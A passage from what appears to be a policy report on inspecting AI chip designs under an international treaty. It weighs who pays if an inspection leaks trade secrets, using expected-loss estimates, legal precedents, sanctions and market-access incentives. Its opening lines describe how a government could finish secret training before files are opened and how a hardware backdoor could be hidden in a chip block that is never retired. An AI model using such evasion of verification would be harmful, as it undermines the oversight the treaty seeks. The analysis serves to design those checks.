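This might deter a company that wants to stay in business, but a government that needed only one year of secret training would finish long before anyone opened the files. The parties would also have to decide when to open blocks that the developer reuses in new chips. If a block could stay closed for as long as new chips contained it, a backdoor would be safest from discovery in a block that the developer never retired.

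### Who pays for a leak

The developer, its licensors and the foundry would bear most of the commercial loss from a leak, while everyone would benefit from the treaty. These companies will therefore ask for more protection than the treaty's members would choose if the members shared that loss.

Suppose a complete leak would cost these companies $1 billion. With the 1.5% leak risk assumed earlier for ten trusted reviewers, the expected loss is $15 million, which over a million accelerators is $15 each, or 0.05% of a $30,000 price. If engineers from a rival state read the files instead, and there were a 50% chance that they passed them on, the expected loss would be $500 million. Spending an extra $200 million to seal the laboratory would therefore make sense if the alternative were the rival engineers, but not if it were the trusted reviewers. If ten designs shared the laboratory, the cost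 would fall to $20 million each, close to the $15 million expected loss with trusted reviewers.

Compensation could move the loss from companies to governments. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. Congress went further when it implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. The law lets companies sue the US government over harm caused by OPCW inspectors, although the convention gives them no claim against the OPCW itself. It also provides for sanctions of at least ten years against foreign companies that knowingly benefit from a leak.

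The United States has used sanctions after an ordinary theft too. In October, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US had sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding. Such penalties may discourage companies from using stolen designs, but they do not compensate the victim. Between treaty partners, they could also start a dispute that disrupts the inspections.

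Any compensation scheme requires deciding what a secret was worth and whether an inspector leaked it. American prosecutors valued memory-chip secrets taken from the company Micron at up to $8.75 billion. One of the accused companies, Taiwan's UMC, pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. To avoid arguments over such different figures, the treaty's members could pay developers a fixed fee for every design they submit. A fee of $15 million would cover the expected loss from leaks by the trusted reviewers, but a developer would still need insurance for the rest of its loss if a design actually leaked.

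Reciprocal access would give each government a reason to protect the other's secrets, but it would do less for the companies. Nvidia would gain nothing from American inspectors reading a Huawei layout, since the inspectors would have to keep it from Nvidia. The exchange would also be uneven as long as one side's chips were better.

Access to the other side's market may be a stronger incentive, as it was for Huawei in Banbury. Nvidia reported about $17 billion in revenue from China in the fiscal year ending in January 2025, more than thirty times the estimated cost of designing a 5-nanometre chip. If passing an inspection settled China's doubts about backdoors and both governments allowed the sales, Nvidia might accept a considerable risk to its secrets. Market access would matter little to a developer that makes chips only for its own data centres.
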